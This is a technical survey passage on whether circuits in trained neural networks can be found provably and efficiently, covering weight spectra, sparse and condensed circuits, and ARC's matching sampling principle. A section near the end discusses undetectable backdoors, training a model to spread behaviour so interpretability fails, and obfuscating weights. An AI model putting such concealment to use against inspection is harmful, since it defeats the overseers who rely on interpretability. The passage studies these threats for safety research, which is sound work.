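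A trace in the weights may reflect memorised data rather than a useful mechanism. If we replace the labels in the earlier 5,000-example case with random numbers of the same average size, there is nothing to learn, but $\hat\beta$ still has length 1 from sampling noise alone. The same calculation gives a largest singular value of 3.36, compared with 3.68 for the real labels. The size of a spike is therefore weak evidence of whether the network has learned something general. A test on new data can distinguish the two cases. The theorems here cover only one or two steps, so they don't establish what a network looks like after it has memorised its whole training set.

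The proofs also rely on simplified training, and these simplifications often determine whether anyone can locate the components responsible.

| Result | How training works in the proof | What locates individual components |
|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | One step on the hidden layer, with output weights fixed | Nothing: every hidden neuron shares the spike |
| Ren, Wang and Lee | One layer and one weight at a time | The rule that sets small weights to zero |
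| Ren, Dandi and colleagues | One layer at a time, using the first group of symbols | Nothing: the readout sorts groups of symbols, not components |
| Nichani and colleagues | First one attention layer, then the other, with exact averages over the data | A restriction that lets only two blocks of weights change |
| Cheng and colleagues | One attention layer with a special objective | An objective that ties each head to a different relationship |

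Training one weight at a time also removes duplicates. If two units compute the same product, the first one trained gets the whole coefficient, which leaves no error for the second to correct. If both weights started at zero and gradient descent updated them together, identical units would each get half, producing the kind of redundant circuit that makes discovery ambiguous. Ren, Wang and Lee list ordinary training of all the layers together as an open problem.

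Simon and colleagues observe that current theories of training mainly predict coarse aggregate statistics. A spike is one of these, but circuit discovery needs to identify individual components. So far, then, training theory gives more support to planted models with a low-rank signal in the weights than to those with a small block of neurons.

Experiments suggest that some of the simplifications are harmless. Nichani and colleagues trained only some blocks because the others stayed small when they trained the full two-layer model. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent (2026)* reports that standard transformers trained from scratch on a related task matched a hand-built three-layer solution in both predictions and attention patterns.

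Depth is a more serious problem for the readout. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner (2026)* compared attention weights with a method that traces a prediction back through the whole network. The attention weights gave a fairly accurate picture of the causal graph in one-layer transformers but revealed little in deep ones. The deep models had still learned the graph, since the tracing method recovered complex graphs more accurately from them than from shallow models.

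## Which assumptions about trained weights can be defended?

Existing proofs about training cover a few steps or heavily simplified procedures. A theorem about circuit discovery in fully trained networks therefore has to assume something about the finished weights. Simon and colleagues accept such assumptions for now, provided that someone eventually derives them from the training process. Such an assumption should pass four tests.

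- It agrees with measurements of real networks.
- It doesn't assume that the circuit is easy to find.
- It is simple enough to support a proof.
- It still holds after a change of architecture or training recipe.

These tests conflict. For example, the distribution that training produces matches measurements perfectly, but nobody has described it precisely enough for a proof. "By the book" analysis, described earlier for the simplex method, handles this conflict by measuring first and then choosing assumptions.

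### Independent Gaussian weights

Many of the proofs described so far, including those about estimating a network's average output, assume that the weights are independent and Gaussian. This assumption isn't about circuits, so it doesn't presuppose that they are easy to find.

Random matrix theory gives a testable prediction for the singular values of a large $m\times n$ matrix whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. Almost all of them lie between $|1-\sqrt{m/n}|$ and $1+\sqrt{m/n}$, and their distribution within that range is given by the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a square matrix, the range is 0 to 2.

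Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared this law with the weights of BERT, a Pythia model and Llama 3.1 8B. The fit depended on the type of matrix. An attention head's query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. In all three models, the query matrices had many singular values above the range the law predicts, while the attention-output matrices mostly stayed close to the law. In Pythia, the fit also varied with depth, and the value matrix in block 20 had far more large singular values than the one in block 2.

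The singular values outside the range seem to reflect what the network learned. Staats and colleagues compared each singular vector with the main directions in which the layer's input activations vary. In one BERT matrix, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for vectors whose singular values lay outside the range and was much lower for those inside it. For random directions in that 768-dimensional space, the largest overlap would be about 0.12.

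A spectrum that matches the law is only weak evidence that the weights are random. The law describes only singular values, and a matrix with the predicted values can have any singular vectors. For example, the planted circuit from the section on planted models, with strength 0.2 and 500 neurons per layer, leaves the largest singular value at about 2. An attention-output matrix could likewise contain a circuit that its spectrum doesn't reveal.

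Training also makes the weights in different layers depend on one another. Take the smallest possible deep network, $f(x)=b\,a\,x$, with one weight in each layer. With very small steps, gradient descent changes $a$ at a rate $-bg$ and $b$ at a rate $-ag$, where the same $g$ measures the error in both cases. It follows that $a^2-b^2$ never changes. If $a$ starts at 0.1 and $b$ at 0.2, then by the time $a$ reaches 2, $b$ is 2.007. Two weights that started independent have become almost equal. Simon and colleagues give the general version for linear networks, in which

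$$W_\ell W_\ell^{\top}-W_{\ell+1}^{\top}W_{\ell+1}$$

stays constant for each pair of neighbouring layers. If the weights start small, the strongest output directions of one layer become the strongest input directions of the next. Networks with ReLU neurons conserve related quantities, although ordinary training with finite steps and random batches conserves them only approximately. This dependence could help a search algorithm, because a circuit's trace in one layer would point to its trace in the next.

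### Interpretability scores on random networks

If trained networks contain structure that random ones lack, interpretability methods should give better results on trained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model then writes an explanation of each feature, and the explanation's accuracy in predicting which words activate the feature determines the feature's score.

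The experiments used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One comparison replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In the larger models, features from the randomised networks scored almost as well as those from the trained ones, but the gap was wider in small models. A control that gave each word a fresh random embedding every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the test does respond to some kinds of missing structure.

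The likely explanation is that text itself has sparse structure, and a random network preserves much of it. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to explain and can exist without training. However, Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of distinct words in trained networks, but not in random ones.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a clearer difference between trained and random transformers by looking at computation instead of individual features. It measured how much each feature after a layer changes when each feature before it changes slightly. In every comparison, far fewer of these pairs were strongly connected in trained transformers than in random ones. Circuits consist of such connections, so this result is more relevant to circuit discovery than the explanation scores. It contradicts the Gaussian assumption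 in a way that should make the search easier, but few connections between features don't guarantee few connections between neurons or heads.

### A random bulk with a few strong directions

The spiked matrices in earlier sections combine random weights with a few strong directions. In simple networks, one gradient step provably produces such a matrix (see the previous section). In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) checked how well spiked matrices describe fully trained networks.

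Fitting the random law worked for LeNet5, a small digit-recognition network designed in 1998. In one layer, most eigenvalues (the squares of the singular values, up to scaling) fitted the law up to its edge at about 3.5, a few lay just above the edge, and several clear outliers reached as high as 25. No version of the law fitted the layer examined in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Nearly every other large network in the study had a heavy-tailed spectrum, in which the number of eigenvalues falls off gradually with their size, roughly as a power law. *Diffract* (2026) repeats the finding for current networks and gives the usual form of the tail as a density proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue and $\alpha$ is between 1.5 and 5.

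The spectral results for planted circuits depend on a threshold that separates signal from noise, and a heavy-tailed spectrum has no natural threshold. Suppose a square matrix has 4,096 eigenvalues. If the weights are random, no eigenvalue should be much above 4, so one at 20 is clearly signal. If the eigenvalues instead follow a power law above 1 with $\alpha=3$, about 256 of them exceed 4 and about 10 exceed 20, so an eigenvalue of 20 no longer stands out.

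Martin and Mahoney point out that a trained matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without heavy-tailed entries, because the tail can come from correlations among many weights of ordinary size. Independent weights with heavy enough tails also produce a heavy-tailed spectrum, but they do so because a few weights are very large. The two kinds of matrix would pose very different search problems, so drawing individual weights from a heavy-tailed distribution is not enough to make a proof apply to trained matrices with heavy-tailed spectra.

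The heavy tail isn't universal either. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compared power-law and exponential fits for separate matrices in transformers and identified those that the power law fit significantly better. Even for those matrices, a better fit than an exponential is weak evidence for a power law, because other distributions can resemble one over a limited range.

The assumption of a few strong directions also fails for the smallest singular values. Staats and colleagues found that some matrices have unusually small singular values that matter, a pattern that adding a few strong directions to a random matrix doesn't produce. They removed the singular values of Pythia's matrices one tenth at a time. In the matrices that feed the MLP layers and read from them, removing the smallest tenth hurt the model more than removing some of the middle tenths. In BERT, removing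 the smallest values before fine-tuning on a question-answering task made no clear difference, but removing them afterwards sharply reduced accuracy.

### Does the bulk contain learned structure?

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, removed about a quarter of the singular values in the attention matrices of two Llama models, taking them from the part of the spectrum that random matrix theory would class as noise. Scores on a test of commonsense sentence completion fell by only 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by 6 and 10 points. The model that lost 6 points on MMLU had started only 10 points above chance, so it lost more than half of its margin over guessing.

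Dewage and colleagues conclude that the bulk contains some learned structure, but an experiment by Staats and colleagues suggests another explanation. Later layers can learn to rely on the details of a random matrix, so worse performance after removing the bulk doesn't prove that training put anything there. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier while keeping its first two layers at their random starting values, then removed most of the singular-value mass from those two layers. Accuracy fell from 46% to chance. The same removal reduced a fully trained network's accuracy from 53.5% to 50%.

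The distinction may matter less for circuit discovery than it seems, because a faithful circuit has to reproduce whatever later layers rely on, including random weights that happen to be useful. An algorithm that discarded the bulk before searching could therefore lose part of the circuit even if the bulk is random.

### How much the spectrum depends on the recipe

Martin and Mahoney trained a small version of AlexNet with different batch sizes (the number of examples used in each training step). With a batch size of 500, its fully connected layers looked random. As they reduced the batch size to 2, the layers' spectrum gradually became heavy-tailed, and the network became more accurate on new images.

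The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, has a similar influence. Adam, which is widely used, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a weight matrix as a whole and makes each update equally strong in all its directions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained language models of 160 million parameters with both. Muon produced much more even singular values from the start of training. Its spectra also hardly varied with the random seed, while Adam's varied considerably. *HTMuon* (2026) instead modifies Muon to make its updates more heavy-tailed, because heavy tails tend to accompany better models.

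Architecture matters too. In some recent models, such as Llama 3 8B, several query heads share one value head. When Dewage and colleagues removed about a fifth of the singular values from that model's value matrices, again from the supposed noise, its MMLU score fell from 66% to 25%, which is chance. Having fewer value heads may cause information to be spread more evenly over the singular values that remain.

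A theorem that assumed a particular spectrum could therefore stop applying when developers changed optimiser. A safer theorem would take the spectrum's shape as a parameter, which a researcher could measure to find the relevant guarantee. Deriving the shape from training would be better still. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studies how large optimiser steps first create an outlier and later stretch the bulk into a heavy tail. Liu proves that Adam's update rule doesn't by itself force the second stage. The proof that a heavy tail appears at the predicted time needs a further condition on how the updates spread across directions. Researchers can measure this condition, but nobody has derived it.

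Assuming in a theorem that the planted direction lies above the spectral threshold is circular, because it amounts to assuming that detection is easy. The direction's strength has to come from measurement or from a theory of training. Even then, the result is a direction in the space of neurons, which may involve all of them.

Simon and colleagues describe one regularity that at least connects directions to behaviour. After training, the first layer's weights $W_1$ often satisfy

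$$W_1^{\top}W_1\;\propto\;\mathbb E_x\big[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^{\top}\big]$$

approximately, where $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how sensitive the output is to each input. The strongest directions in the weights are then the ones that affect the output most. Theorists have only partial explanations of this rule. It also identifies important combinations of inputs, not the hidden neurons that process them.

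### Random weights that fit the data

A more subtle assumption treats a trained network as a random network that happens to fit its training data. Let $P(w)$ be the starting distribution of the weights, called the prior, and let $S$ be the training data. The distribution that remains after discarding every network that doesn't fit is the posterior,

$$P(w\mid S)=\frac{P(w)\,\mathbf 1[f_w\text{ fits }S]}{\Pr[\text{random weights fit }S]} ,$$

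where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The posterior tends to favour simple functions because random weights produce them more often. For example, consider a single neuron with two inputs, each 1 or −1, that outputs the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$, where the three parameters are independent standard Gaussians. It can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions. Six of these depend on at most one input, and each has a probability of 10.8%. The other eight depend on both inputs, like AND and OR, and each has a probability of 4.4%.

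Now suppose the data contain two examples. The output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and −1 when both are −1. Four functions fit these examples equally well, but the neuron is more likely to compute the simpler ones. Copying the first input and copying the second each have a posterior probability of 36%, while AND and OR each have 14%.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks share such a bias. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input, although the training data alone didn't determine those pictures. We would expect this if the data and a shared preference for certain functions together determined the result, but it doesn't show that the preference matches the posterior's.

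A direct comparison is only practical for small networks or with approximations. The obvious way to sample the posterior is to draw random weights until a network fits the training labels. If the labels were 40 independent coin flips, this would take about $10^{12}$ draws. Simple labels need fewer, but the method is far from practical for a language model's training data.

Even if the posterior predicted the right functions, it could predict the wrong weights. The posterior depends on the architecture, the prior and the data, but not on the optimiser or the batch size. Since the optimiser and batch size change the spectrum so much, one posterior can't describe all the resulting networks. The comparison isn't perfect, because networks trained with different optimisers usually don't fit the data equally well. For example, Wang and colleagues' Muon model had a lower error than their Adam model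 after 10,000 steps.

A simple function also does not imply an easy search, as the clique network showed. The posterior may even favour large circuits. Suppose that 100 hidden neurons contribute independent standard Gaussian amounts to an output, and that fitting the data requires a total of 50. Given that total, each neuron contributes 0.5 on average. Even a circuit made of the largest contributors would need about 30 neurons to reach 50.

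If the contributions had heavy tails, an unusually large total would most likely come from one very large contribution, and one neuron might be enough. The posterior therefore predicts small circuits only under some priors. It passes the test of not assuming an easy search, but nobody has yet used it to prove that the search is easy. The closest existing work, the statistical-physics analysis by Barbier and colleagues described earlier, concerns learning a network's weights from examples.

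### Sparse weights

Ordinary trained networks have few weights that are exactly zero, so sparsity doesn't describe them, but developers can enforce it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

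They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks of their own design, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. They optimized which neurons and channels to keep, and held the rest at their average activations. At the same pretraining loss and task accuracy, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. Two neurons detect that a quotation mark occurred and which type it was, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so there are about 350 million ways to choose nine of them, and a computer could plausibly try them all. In a circuit for counting nested brackets, the six main channels have 283 connections, and supporting components add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues expect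 that this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

The bracket circuit measures nesting depth by averaging over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the full sparse model failed on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models use a similar mechanism, even though their circuits are harder to isolate.

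Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense one. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model switch to the other quotation mark.

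Sparse weights alone don't make the search easy. In the clique network, each edge neuron has two incoming connections. If the graph has 2,000 vertices, one in 1,000 of the possible weights between the vertex and edge layers is nonzero, the same proportion as in OpenAI's sparsest models. Finding the minimum circuit is still NP-hard for such networks in general. The provable algorithm of Arora and colleagues, from the section on planted circuits, needs connections that are both sparse and randomly placed. Nobody has shown that training places the remaining connections randomly enough.

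### Training a behaviour into a smaller circuit

Developers can also change an existing model so that one behaviour uses fewer connections. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, repeats the following steps.

1. Rank the remaining connections by an attribution score and remove the weakest, at first 30% of them.
2. Train a small set of additional weights so that the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's outputs.
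3. Keep the result only if accuracy on the behaviour has fallen by at most 5 percentage points and the model's perplexity on other text, a measure of its prediction error, has risen by at most 5%. Otherwise, undo the cut and try a smaller one.

The experiments covered four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the best one attribution found in the original model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without the additional training, the same search gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the improvement came from changing the weights.

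Some circuits became small enough to check exhaustively. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 circuits with at most 13 connections each and found that 11 had no smaller faithful subset. In the worst of the other eight, the method had kept 12 connections when three were enough. Perplexity on a separate set of articles rose by a median of 9%, a modest loss of capability but more than the limit set during training.

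These results show that training can control how easy a circuit is to find. They don't show that ordinary training makes circuits easy to find, because the procedure selects for circuits that an attribution method can identify. A condensed circuit also describes the altered model rather than the original, although it gave the original model's answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples.

### Inputs, behaviours and deliberate concealment

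After Senthil Kumar condensed name completion, a standard search returned a circuit 16 times smaller for that behaviour, but the other three behaviours were as hard to localise as before. A single network can therefore contain both easy and hard circuits, and a distribution over weights doesn't determine which one a researcher will ask about.

An average-case theorem needs a joint distribution over networks, inputs and behaviours. The subset-sum example showed why the inputs matter. The behaviours matter because researchers tend to study simple ones, which are weak evidence about a behaviour picked at random. For example, Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for close study partly because they looked simple. One could choose behaviours more fairly by sampling a model's predictions on ordinary text and identifying which components produced each one, although many of these predictions might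 have no small circuit.

Later training can unintentionally change the distribution. Senthil Kumar cites Zhang and others, who found that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning spreads a behaviour's attribution scores over more connections. A theorem about a pretrained model might therefore not apply to the version a company releases.

Deliberate concealment is a harder problem. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a developer can plant undetectable backdoors in the weights of some networks. A developer could also try to reverse condensation by rewarding a model for spreading a behaviour over many components. An algorithm with an average-case guarantee can still fail on rare networks, and someone who wants to hide a mechanism will look for one of them. Assumptions about honestly trained weights cannot rule this out, so a safety argument would need separate evidence of how the network was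 trained.

Enforced sparsity is the easiest of these assumptions to defend because a developer can verify it by counting the nonzero weights, but it applies only to networks that someone has deliberately made sparse. For ordinary networks, no assumption passes all four tests.

| Assumption | Agrees with measurements? | Avoids assuming an easy search? | Supports a proof? | Survives a new architecture or recipe? |
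|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian weights | Roughly, for the spectra of some attention-output matrices | Yes | Yes, for average outputs and learning from examples | No, the fit depends on the matrix type and batch size |
| Random bulk plus a few strong directions | In small networks; large ones often have heavy tails | Only if measurement or training theory sets the strength | Yes, for finding strong directions | No, the optimiser and batch size change the spectrum |
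| Posterior | Plausible for functions, doubtful for weights | Yes | Not yet for circuits | Partly, since it covers any architecture but ignores the optimiser |
| Sparse weights in ordinary networks | No | Yes | Only if the connections are also placed randomly | No |
| Sparse weights enforced in training | Yes, by construction | Yes | Only if the connections are also placed randomly | Only where developers accept the cost |
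| Behaviour condensed by further training | Yes, for the chosen behaviour | No | No, but exhaustive checks are possible for the smallest circuits | Worked in most tests on eight models |

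## Could a record of training make the circuit easier to find?

Nobody has a precise description of the weight distribution that training produces. If a proof could do without that description, it could use this distribution instead of guessing one. Whoever trains a network can keep the seed, the starting weights and every update along with the final weights. An algorithm that reads this record might not need a theory of what trained weights look like.

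### Subtracting the starting weights

The spiked matrix from the section on planted circuits shows how much a record could help. In the hard case, a circuit of strength $\lambda=0.2$ involves 500 of a million neurons in each layer, and known methods can't practically find it from the weights $W=\lambda uv^{\top}+Z$. Suppose that $Z$ is the starting weights and that training adds only the circuit. Then

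$$W-Z=\lambda uv^{\top}$$

has exactly 250,000 nonzero entries, and their rows and columns identify the circuit's neurons.

Real training changes the other weights too. If those changes behave like independent noise a tenth as large as the starting weights, the circuit's strength relative to the noise in $W-Z$ is $0.2/0.1=2$. This is twice the spectral threshold, so the singular vectors reveal the circuit. This calculation is not a published theorem, and it assumes that training adds the circuit as a small block. In the one-step theorems about gradient descent, training instead adds a direction that involves every hidden neuron, and subtracting the starting weights wouldn't reduce it to a few neurons.

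### The matching sampling principle

The most developed proposal for using a training record is about estimating a network's average output. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate such an average, a method that reasons from the network's structure can do at least as well in the same time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The center's theorem for wide random networks covers a special case with no learned structure to explain.

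Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$ that turns a string $x$ of random bits into a number. In the first version of the principle, every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most proportional to the length of $\theta$. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, three conditions must hold.

1. $G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)$ takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
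2. Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$, which is what one expects from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples.
3. $G$ is "mechanistic".

For example, a logic circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple gate-by-gate calculation predicts 50%. Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 settings give 1. The explanation is then that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator uses its time to check the 1,024 settings. If it has time for only some of them, it uses 50% as the estimate for the rest.

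This first version is trivial, because $\pi$ can simply contain the average and $G$ can copy it. To repair it, the Alignment Research Center gives the network a second input $c$, called the context, and asks for the average over $x$ in a randomly chosen context:

$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

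A 100-bit context allows about $10^{30}$ different averages, far too many for $\pi$ to list. A 20-bit context allows only about a million, and the explanation of a billion-weight network could list them all, so the repair works only with long contexts. The principle can't require accuracy in every context, because the context might be a program for the network to run, and an explanation fixed in advance can't cover every program.

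"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes it roughly as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a crude calculation predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern must give $100/2^n$, where $n$ is the number of input bits, because the tests change its predictions for only those 100 inputs.

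Without the third condition, ordinary sampling would satisfy the principle even with an empty explanation, so the whole content of the conjecture depends on an undefined word. Hilton (2025) says in *Low probability estimation* that researchers at the center now disagree about only a few cases, but that outsiders can't yet check the definition.

### Train and explain

An explanation that exists may still be impossible to find. The "train and explain" version of the principle therefore requires an algorithm that produces the explanation in about the time that training takes:

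$$\mathbb E_{c,s}\Big[\big(G(T(s),E(s),c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_{c,s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big].$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $s$ | The random seed, which determines the starting weights and the choice of data at each step |
| $T$ | The training algorithm, which turns the seed into weights $\theta=T(s)$ |
| $E$ | The explaining algorithm, which turns the same seed into an explanation $\pi=E(s)$ in time at most proportional to $T$'s |
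| $c$, $x$ | The random context, and the random input to average over |
| $G$ | The estimator, which receives the weights, the explanation and the context, and must still be mechanistic |
| $\varepsilon$ | The tolerance, which allows $G$ about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs' worth of time |

The estimator $G$ depends only on the architecture, while $E$ may be designed for the training algorithm $T$, which can be anything. Since $E$ has the seed and about as much time as $T$, it can rerun the training and inspect every step. The guarantee is an average over seeds, so it is an average-case statement about exactly the distribution that training produces. The estimate can still be far off on rare seeds, but at most 1% of seeds can have a squared error more than 100 times the average.

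Sometimes the record explains behavior that no analysis of the weights could. Suppose that $T$ draws many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's average is high by luck, so no structure in its weights accounts for it. $E$ has a record of the selection and can report the luck, but $G$ can't quickly verify the report and must rely on it. The Alignment Research Center accepts unverifiable explanations because checking them could require multiplying $G$'s allowed time by the number of parameters. By contrast, the no-coincidence conjecture described earlier requires a verifier that rejects bad advice for most random circuits. An outsider who doesn't trust the developer would need a check of this kind.

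### Can explanations be as cheap as models?

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), Paul Christiano argued that a record of training might make the circuit easier to find. If training were blind trial and error, and an explanation took no more bits to write down than the model, then finding the explanation by trial and error would take no longer than finding the model. Real training changes the model in small steps, so the argument requires that an equally small change be enough to update the explanation after each step.

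However, explanations can be larger than what they explain. Christiano's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but the explanation for a regularity in the grid may be a particular pattern of 250 cells. Such a pattern can have a large effect only if it often arises by chance as the game runs, so a search that uses no more computation than running the game should also find it. Christiano therefore proposed a looser bound on the search, equal to the computation needed to find the model and run it. He had no strong argument that this bound always holds, and no convincing counterexample.

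In the later *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives "less than 50-50" odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it.

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center, is more sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he objects that an explaining algorithm must decide which of a network's many regularities to include in the explanation, and that nobody knows how to do this. Christiano replied in 2026 that the newer plan avoids this decision. A single explanation would cover all the learned structure, and the estimator would work out unstructured details when a question required them. This makes the plan more ambitious but easier to refute, because its supporters can no longer dismiss a hard case as an unexplainable fact about the network.

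### Results on trained networks

The first trained case that the center tackled has one very wide hidden layer. The hidden neurons' weight vectors $w_i$ stay random, and training sets only the output weights $v_i$ in

$$f(x)=\sum_i v_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

A final activation function then turns $f(x)$ into the output. Cumulant propagation, the method for random networks, ignores high-order cumulants, but for some choices of $v$ these are the largest. The Alignment Research Center instead approximates $f$ by a polynomial. The explanation stores the coefficients of each degree $d$ in a table with $n_0^d$ entries, where $n_0$ is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the network has about 100 million weights. The degree-3 table has a million entries and the degree-4 table has 100 million. An explanation about as large as the network can therefore include tables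 up to degree 4.

The estimator must then combine the tables to find the distribution of $f(x)$. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For narrower hidden layers, the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution. Its later results cover random instances, such as the random logical formulas and random matrices in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026). *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves turning learned structure into advice.

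Even a complete solution would be a weak test of the training record. If the weight vectors have length 1, the degree-$d$ table is

$$b_d\sum_i v_i\,w_i^{\otimes d},$$

where $w_i^{\otimes d}$ lists all products of $d$ entries of $w_i$, and $b_d$ depends only on the activation function. Anyone with the final weights can calculate this. For degree 3 and 100 inputs, it takes about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, which is less than many training runs. Watching the training might save time here, but it provides no information that the weights lack.

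For learned networks in general, Wu and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that estimation seems "likely to require access to the training trajectory". They suggest splitting the weights into a structured part that training selected and a random part. In a companion post, the Alignment Research Center suggests that the explanation could describe a distribution from which the network's weights look like a typical draw. Each trained network would then have its own weight distribution, so one assumption would not have to fit them all.

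The post also points out a flaw in this idea. A network could first apply a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The function's output might have a simple pattern that controls the network's behaviour, even though the weights look random. The explanation would then have to describe the output rather than the weights.

Even very small trained networks are difficult to understand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) includes recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The center's researchers estimated the accuracy of a 10-parameter network by hand, to within one part in 13,000, and they more or less understand one with 32 parameters. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%, and they worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One approximately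 tracks the largest number before the latest, and another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Most of the other 11 have denser connections and remain unexplained.

Sampling is hard to match because 10,000 runs estimate this network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The center would regard matching it on this network as a major breakthrough, and in August *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described the goal as surprisingly difficult. The hand analyses used only the final weights, so they don't show whether a training record would have made the task easier.

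### Where a record helps

A record helps most when the process that produced the network contained information about the circuit. In the distribution built from planted cliques, where finding the circuit from the weights is probably hard, the generating program uses its seed to choose the clique's vertices. Anyone with the seed can rerun the program and read off the circuit. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are similar, because the program that plants a backdoor has to generate the backdoor's secret.

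One reason *A Mike's-Eye View* gives for watching training is that someone could deliberately scramble the trained network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to rewrite programs so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was the original. If someone scrambled a network this way after training, the training record would still contain the readable version. But a circuit in the readable version isn't a circuit in the scrambled one, which has different components and may have no small circuit.

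A record of training doesn't help when the circuit exists by accident. Suppose a program draws an ordinary random graph, plants nothing in it, and builds the clique network for cliques three-quarters as large as the largest. Such cliques exist, but known polynomial-time algorithms find only cliques about half as large as the largest. If each bit of the seed determines whether one edge is present, the seed contains no information that the graph doesn't. The same applies to the working subnetworks in random networks, since nobody chose them when drawing the weights. A theorem that relies on the training record would therefore have to assume that training built the circuit.

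People who receive only the final weights can't subtract the starting weights and have no seed to give to $E$. Saving a billion weights, at two bytes each, at every one of 100,000 training steps would take 200 terabytes. Running $E$ alongside training avoids this storage but could double the computation, and only the developer can do it. Outsiders could repeat the training if they had the code, data and seed, but they would need as much computation as the original run and arithmetic that reproduces it exactly. Releasing just the starting weights takes much less storage, because they take up no more space than the network. Developers who publish a model both before and after fine-tuning already allow this subtraction for the fine-tuning stage.

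### Why an explanation is not a circuit

Train and explain could succeed without making circuits easy to find, because the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano hopes for an explanation of roughly a trillion parameters for a network with a trillion parameters. Specifying which 500 of a million neurons form a circuit takes only about 6,200 bits.

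The estimator might still help to check circuits. If the context $c$ is a choice of circuit, and the output is 1 when that circuit and the full network disagree on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, then the average output over $x$ is the circuit's error rate. However, the guarantee is an average over random contexts, so, like the theorems for random networks, it doesn't extend to a circuit that a search selected. Christiano allows for this by saying that a very specific question of $n$ bits may need another $n$ bits of advice. For the 500-neuron circuit, that would mean about 6,200 extra bits, and the principle provides no way to find either the circuit or the advice.
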